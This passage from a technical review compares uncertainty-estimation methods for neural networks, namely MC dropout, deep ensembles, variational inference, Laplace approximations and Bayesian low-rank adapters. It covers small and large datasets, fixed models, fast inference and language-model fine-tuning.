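With 16 processors and batches of 2,048 images, parallel sampling had a mean absolute calibration error of 0.053, versus 0.153 for dividing the data. The extra variety of training images may explain much of this difference. For dropout in a small electricity-forecasting network, efficiency fell sharply beyond four processors because communication took longer than the calculations. Ordinary dropout training gains little from parallel sampling because it needs only one mask per example.

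### Small and large datasets

The width of the posterior matters most when data are scarce, which is also when dropout's spread is hardest to trust. Valdenegro-Toro used several methods to train models on increasingly large samples from a noisy sine curve. The uncertainty of ensembles and Flipout fell as the sample grew, while dropout's looked about the same. Dropout's uncertainty did fall in a two-class problem, but the plots show total entropy, which also falls when individual passes become more confident.

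For small tables of data, the evidence moderately favours microcanonical ensembles, since they took only minutes and improved on plain ensembles. Variational inference is a reasonable choice for models trained from scratch on small image datasets, as its detection results on MNIST showed. The evidence that it beats dropout there is weak, because it comes mainly from the small radio galaxy study.

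A full posterior method with a poor prior can still do badly, as HMC did with 50 training digits. A deep ensemble is safer when the user has no good reason to choose a particular prior.

On large datasets, dropout has generally outperformed standard VI, including on the astronomical spectra. IVON is probably the better choice for a new network, but its advantage in direct comparisons with dropout comes mainly from one small architecture on CIFAR-10. Microcanonical sampling with exact gradients is impractical at this scale because its running time grew roughly with the square of the number of examples. If the budget allows five training runs, a deep ensemble beats both families on most tests of accuracy and on shifted data.

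Gillis and Trappenberg cite two studies which found that the advantage of ensembles looks smaller once every method is calibrated, and they recommend comparing methods at equal computation. When inputs will stay close to the training data, one network with temperature scaling may therefore be enough.

### Dropout layers, batch normalisation and architecture

If a network was trained with dropout, leaving it on when making predictions is the obvious first experiment, because it needs no new training. Adding dropout to a network trained without it is risky, because the network may rely on large inputs that nearly cancel, which training with dropout would have discouraged. For example, a unit might add inputs of 10 and −9 to get 1. At a dropout rate of 0.1, with the surviving inputs scaled up to preserve the average, that sum has a standard deviation of 4.5.

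For a network trained without dropout, the last-layer Laplace approximation is the safer choice, or SWAG if some further training is possible. This advice is based mostly on how the methods work. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, the Laplace approximation improved calibration and detection only slightly, so temperature scaling is worth trying first.

Dropout and deep ensembles are better suited to networks that use batch normalisation. Barton and colleagues had to switch it off for VI, and Shen and colleagues report that IVON works poorly with it, though neither group identified the cause. Dropout users need to keep the masks on when making predictions, while still using the normalisation averages stored during training. Some software libraries change both settings with one command, so using it to turn on dropout makes the prediction for an image depend on the other images in its batch.

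For convolutional networks, the evidence favours a deep ensemble if there is enough compute for several training runs. With one run, IVON has a slight advantage over dropout if the network doesn't use batch normalisation. There is less evidence on transformers. Özdemir and colleagues show that variational training is feasible but don't compare its predictions with dropout's. Microcanonical sampling changed the accuracy of three small attention-based classifiers of film reviews by no more than 0.2 points compared with a plain ensemble, and it clearly improved the likelihood of only one.

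### Fixed models and limited time

The eight pretrained ImageNet models in the study of Weiss and Tonella already contained dropout layers, so turning them on required no retraining. With the threshold set to reject 10% of correct validation predictions, the average results on corrupted images were:

| Score | Images accepted | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence, one pass | 54% | 75% |
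| Average confidence, MC dropout | 52% | 76% |

Dropout accepted slightly fewer images and was slightly more accurate on them, so it had no real advantage. Results on clean images were just as close. All eight models belong to one family, EfficientNet, and another architecture might benefit more from dropout. Still, the evidence moderately favours ordinary confidence with temperature scaling for a fixed model if the user has some labelled examples. The Laplace approximation is an alternative if the user can also get the training data, which it needs to compute the curvature.

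When each prediction has to be fast, methods that need one pass have a clear advantage. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaces sampling from a variational posterior with a single calculation of means and variances. If a weight and its input are independent Gaussians, their product has mean $\mu_w\mu_x$ and variance

$$\sigma_w^2\mu_x^2 + \mu_w^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\sigma_x^2$$

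If two independent variables have means of 2 and 3 and variances of 0.25 and 1, their product has mean 6 and variance 6.5. The network adds these means and variances within each layer and approximates the output of every activation function with another Gaussian. This calculation ignores correlations between units. On embedded processors, Klein's optimised version was several orders of magnitude faster than a basic implementation that sampled the weights, though part of the speedup came from better software.

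The fastest method in Klein's comparison, ahead of MC dropout and a full deep ensemble, was a last-layer ensemble, in which several output layers share the rest of the network and are trained to make different predictions. On speed, one-pass and last-layer methods are therefore strongly preferable to dropout, but their uncertainty estimates can miss anything the shared layers fail to represent. If several processors are available, running a full deep ensemble in parallel avoids this compromise.

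### Fine-tuning language models

Full variational training now works for fairly large language models. Shen and colleagues used IVON, a variational method, to train a GPT-2 model with 773 million weights from scratch. The model reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 when trained with AdamW, a standard version of Adam. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Averaging over weight samples improved the result further, but only with more than eight samples.

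Their fine-tuning results are less convincing. IVON generally did slightly better than AdamW at fine-tuning DeBERTa, a model with 440 million weights, on eight language tasks. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, IVON reached 91.7% accuracy and AdamW 91.0%. But DeBERTa's developers had reported 92.7% with AdamW, a result Shen and colleagues could not reproduce. These tests also used only IVON's mean weights, so they don't measure the benefit of averaging predictions over sampled weights or the quality of IVON's uncertainty estimates.

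Bayesian low-rank adapters reduce training and storage requirements by leaving the pretrained weights fixed. An adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Laplace-LoRA fits a Laplace approximation to the adapter after fine-tuning, while BLoB learns a Gaussian over adapter weights during fine-tuning. Storing 30 samples of the adapter would take only 12% as much space as the original matrix. Prediction still takes a lot of compute, because each sampled adapter changes the inputs to all later layers and so needs its own pass through most of the model.

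Dropout in an adapter requires the same computation at prediction time, and the spread of its predictions depends on how much the adapter contributes. If fine-tuning changes the model only slightly, the dropout masks hardly change its answers, even on subjects that the pretrained model learned little about. A posterior over the adapter's weights can be wider where the fine-tuning data provide little information, but it also leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

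Seligmann and colleagues found that two forms of variational inference beat dropout in tests on text, but this is only weak evidence about much larger models that generate text. Deep ensembles whose members shared pretrained weights gained almost nothing in those tests, so training more members would be a poor use of computation for these larger models. Temperature scaling on held-out answers is a first step that takes less computation.
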